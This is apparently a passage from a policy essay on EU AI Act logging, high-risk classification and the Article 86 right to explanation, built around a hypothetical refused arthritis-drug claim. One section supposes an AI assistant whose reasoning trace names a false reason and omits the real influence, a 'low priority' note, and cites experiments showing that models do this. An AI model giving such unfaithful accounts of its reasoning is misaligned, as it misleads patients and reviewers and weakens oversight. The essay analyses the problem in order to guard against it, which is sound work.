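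Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system works. Under Articles 19 and 26, providers and deployers must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. None of these articles mentions reasoning traces. A log could show when someone used the system and what it recommended without containing any of the model's reasoning.

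### Which medical and legal systems are high-risk

Under the AI Act, a system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product or part of one, or because Annex III lists its use. Medical software is usually high-risk for the first reason, if device law requires an outside body to assess it. Simple devices that manufacturers certify themselves are not high-risk, according to RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*.

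The second route covers some decisions about access to care. The examples of high-risk systems in the European Commission's *Essential Services* include software that assesses eligibility for public healthcare benefits and software that prioritises patients in emergency departments. Annex III also lists the pricing of health insurance, but the Commission says it doesn't cover software that handles health insurance claims.

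Whether court software is high-risk depends on how closely it is involved in judging. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* classes a tool as high-risk if it drafts judgments, or if it analyses the facts of a case and suggests which precedents apply. Keyword search and transcription are generally not high-risk. A chatbot on a court's website that tells visitors about deadlines and available remedies is generally not high-risk either, although someone without a lawyer could lose their case if it gives them the wrong deadline.

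A private lawyer's research tool is generally not high-risk either. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines exclude tools used by lawyers because lawyers do not act "on behalf of a judicial authority". The guidelines are not binding. A tool used by a lawyer acting as an arbitrator may be high-risk, because the category also includes alternative dispute resolution.

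| System | High-risk? | High-risk duties start | Can Article 86 apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment software that needs outside assessment as a medical device | Yes | 2 August 2028 | Only if Annex III also lists its use |
| Public authority's check on eligibility for healthcare | Yes | 2 December 2027 | Yes |
| Emergency department triage without clinical assessment | Yes | 2 December 2027 | Yes |
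| Health insurance pricing | Yes | 2 December 2027 | Yes |
| Health insurance claims handling | No | – | No |
| Choosing precedents for a judge from the facts | Yes | 2 December 2027 | Yes |
| Private lawyer's research tool | Generally no | – | No |

The dates come from the 2026 amendments, which the European Union published on 24 July. The duties had been due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for regulated products. Medical software may have fewer duties, because the Commission must specify by August 2027 where existing product law already gives equivalent protection, and it can then limit requirements, including those in Articles 12 to 14.

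### The right to an explanation in Article 86

Article 86 gives people affected by a decision the right to an explanation from the deployer if the deployer based the decision on the output of an Annex III system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken" (European Commission, *Article 86*).

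Unlike the GDPR right, the right in Article 86 does not depend on the decision being fully automated. An official who reviews an assistant's recommendation to refuse a request and agrees with it still has to explain the refusal. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, argues that it may have limited effect alongside the GDPR. But it covers decisions with human involvement, which the GDPR tends not to cover. A more serious limit is that the right applies only to high-risk systems listed in Annex III, not to high-risk systems in general, as Ankolekar describes it. A patient whose doctor follows the output of a high-risk medical device usually can't rely on it.

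The right has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The amendments left that general application date unchanged, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows, and postponed only parts of a different chapter. But the right may be of little use before December 2027. The rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk doesn't apply until then, so a deployer could argue that no system yet qualifies. The duty to tell people that such a system helped decide their case starts on the same day, and someone who doesn't know software was involved is unlikely to ask about it.

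If a system was on the market before the high-risk duties started, the Act generally applies to its operators only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change.

### A patient refused an arthritis drug

Suppose that in 2028 a woman with rheumatoid arthritis asks a public health fund to pay for a biologic, an expensive drug that targets part of the immune system. Suppose also that the fund requires patients to have tried two standard drugs for at least 12 weeks each, unless side effects forced them to stop. An AI assistant that came onto the market that year reads her file and recommends refusal, and an official agrees.

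She took the first drug, methotrexate, for eight months. She took the second, sulfasalazine, for only ten weeks, because a blood test showed that her white cell count had fallen dangerously low. Her clinic never sent the fund the test result.

Going by the Commission's examples, this assistant is high-risk because it recommends whether she should get a public healthcare benefit. If it had only summarised her medical reports for an official who had to review them before deciding, it would probably have been exempt. A summary that left out something important could have led to the same refusal, but she would have had no right to an explanation under Article 86.

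She asks the fund why it refused. The fund could send her the full 4,000-word trace, which covers her medical history, whether 10 weeks is close enough to 12, an old prescription for depression and the price of the biologic. Halfway through is a note that the file gives no reason for stopping sulfasalazine.

The fund could instead send her a half-page letter explaining that it refused the biologic because her prescriptions covered only ten weeks of sulfasalazine and her file gave no reason for stopping. It would tell her that it would have approved the biologic if she had taken sulfasalazine for two more weeks, or if her file had shown that side effects made her stop. It would also tell her that an AI assistant recommended the refusal and that an official checked the dates and agreed. She would know straight away to ask her clinic for the blood test.

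| Legal test | Full trace | Main factors and what would have changed the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Concise and intelligible (*Dun & Bradstreet*) | No | Yes |
| Procedure and principles actually applied (*Dun & Bradstreet*) | Uncertain, because it may omit the real cause | Only if the fund has checked that the account is true |
| Which personal data the fund used (*Dun & Bradstreet*) | Mentions some, among much else | Yes, if the fund lists them |
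| The assistant's role in the procedure (Article 86) | No, because the model wrote it before the official decided | Yes, if the fund describes what the official did |
| Main elements of the decision (Article 86) | Buried, and may differ from the official's reasons | Yes |

*Dun & Bradstreet* would bind the fund only if the official did little more than approve the recommendation, but it is the best available guide to what a meaningful explanation contains. The letter does better on every test if it is true. If the fund simply asked a model to justify the refusal, the letter would be an after-the-fact explanation and could be as misleading as any other.

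The fund can test part of the letter. It can change ten weeks to twelve in a copy of her file and rerun the same version of the assistant several times, because its answers may vary. If the assistant recommended refusal in 19 of 20 runs before the change and approval in 18 of 20 afterwards, the length of treatment clearly mattered. The fund can test the side effect the same way. It also has to confirm the reasons with the official, because rerunning the assistant doesn't reveal what the official was thinking.

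Statements about what would have changed the outcome can still mislead, because several changes might have reversed the refusal and the fund could mention only the one it finds easiest to defend. The letter should therefore list all the main factors, including any she can't change. If her age counted against her, for example, she may be able to argue that the fund had no right to consider it.

Ankolekar recommends that explanations for patients also cover the system's confidence, its important limitations and the patient's alternatives. The alternatives would be most useful to this woman, who still needs treatment while she appeals.

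### A trace that misleads the appeal

Suppose the assistant really recommended refusal because an official who handled an earlier application had written "low priority" in the file, but its trace gave the ten weeks as the reason and didn't mention the note. Experiments with planted hints show that models do leave out influences like this. The woman uses her appeal to send the fund a blood test that disproves the stated reason, but the assistant recommends refusal again because that reason hadn't affected its recommendation.

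This is a serious objection to giving her the trace as an explanation, and it applies equally to a letter based on the trace.

The trace could still help an expert who reviews the case, because she would treat it as evidence to test. She can compare it with the file, notice that it never mentions the note, and run the assistant again without the note. If the trace cites the woman's nationality as a reason for refusal, the reviewer has a strong lead, but a trace that doesn't mention her nationality doesn't prove it played no part.

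This reply depends on someone carrying out such a review. Few patients could pay for one, so the body that hears appeals, or a regulator, would have to provide it.

### Keeping traces without showing them

The fund could store every reasoning trace and show it only to reviewers. The official would not see a long argument that might persuade her for bad reasons, and the patient would get a short explanation. If the patient appealed, a reviewer could examine what the model wrote at the time instead of a trace from a second run.

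The six-month minimum for logs may be too short for this. If the fund refuses her in January and takes until June to reject an internal appeal, the case might not reach a court before September. A fund that chooses to keep traces should hold them until the time for any challenge has passed. It should then delete them, because the GDPR doesn't allow organisations to keep personal data for longer than they need to.

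The fund shouldn't assume that a stored trace will stay private. A trace about a patient contains her personal data, and Article 15 entitles her to a copy of that data even when a person made the decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet*, the CJEU said CK's right of access covered the credit profile the agency had created, so a patient could plausibly claim access to the information about her in a trace.

Where the right to meaningful information applies and a reasoning trace contains a trade secret or information about someone else, the judgment requires the organisation to give the protected material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person can see. The CJEU rejected an Austrian rule that generally refused access whenever it would reveal a business or trade secret. The disclosure procedure would suit traces well, because the authority or court could read everything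 while the patient received only the parts relevant to her challenge.

If the assistant uses a closed model, the fund has no readable trace to keep. It can still store the file as the model received it, the model's version, the recommendation and any changes the official made. A reviewer would need all of these to rerun the case even with a trace. Under the 2026 amendments, the EU's AI Office can order some companies to keep data and documents. This power mainly covers systems built by the underlying model's developer or by a company in the same group. It wouldn't normally cover an assistant that a separate firm built for the fund on OpenAI's model.

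Storing traces also creates a large collection of sensitive medical information that someone could steal or misuse, and the traces don't help patients if nobody reads them. The fund could have reviewers examine the trace whenever an appeal reverses a refusal. Reviewers should also examine a random sample of the other refusals, because some patients will accept a wrong decision without appealing.
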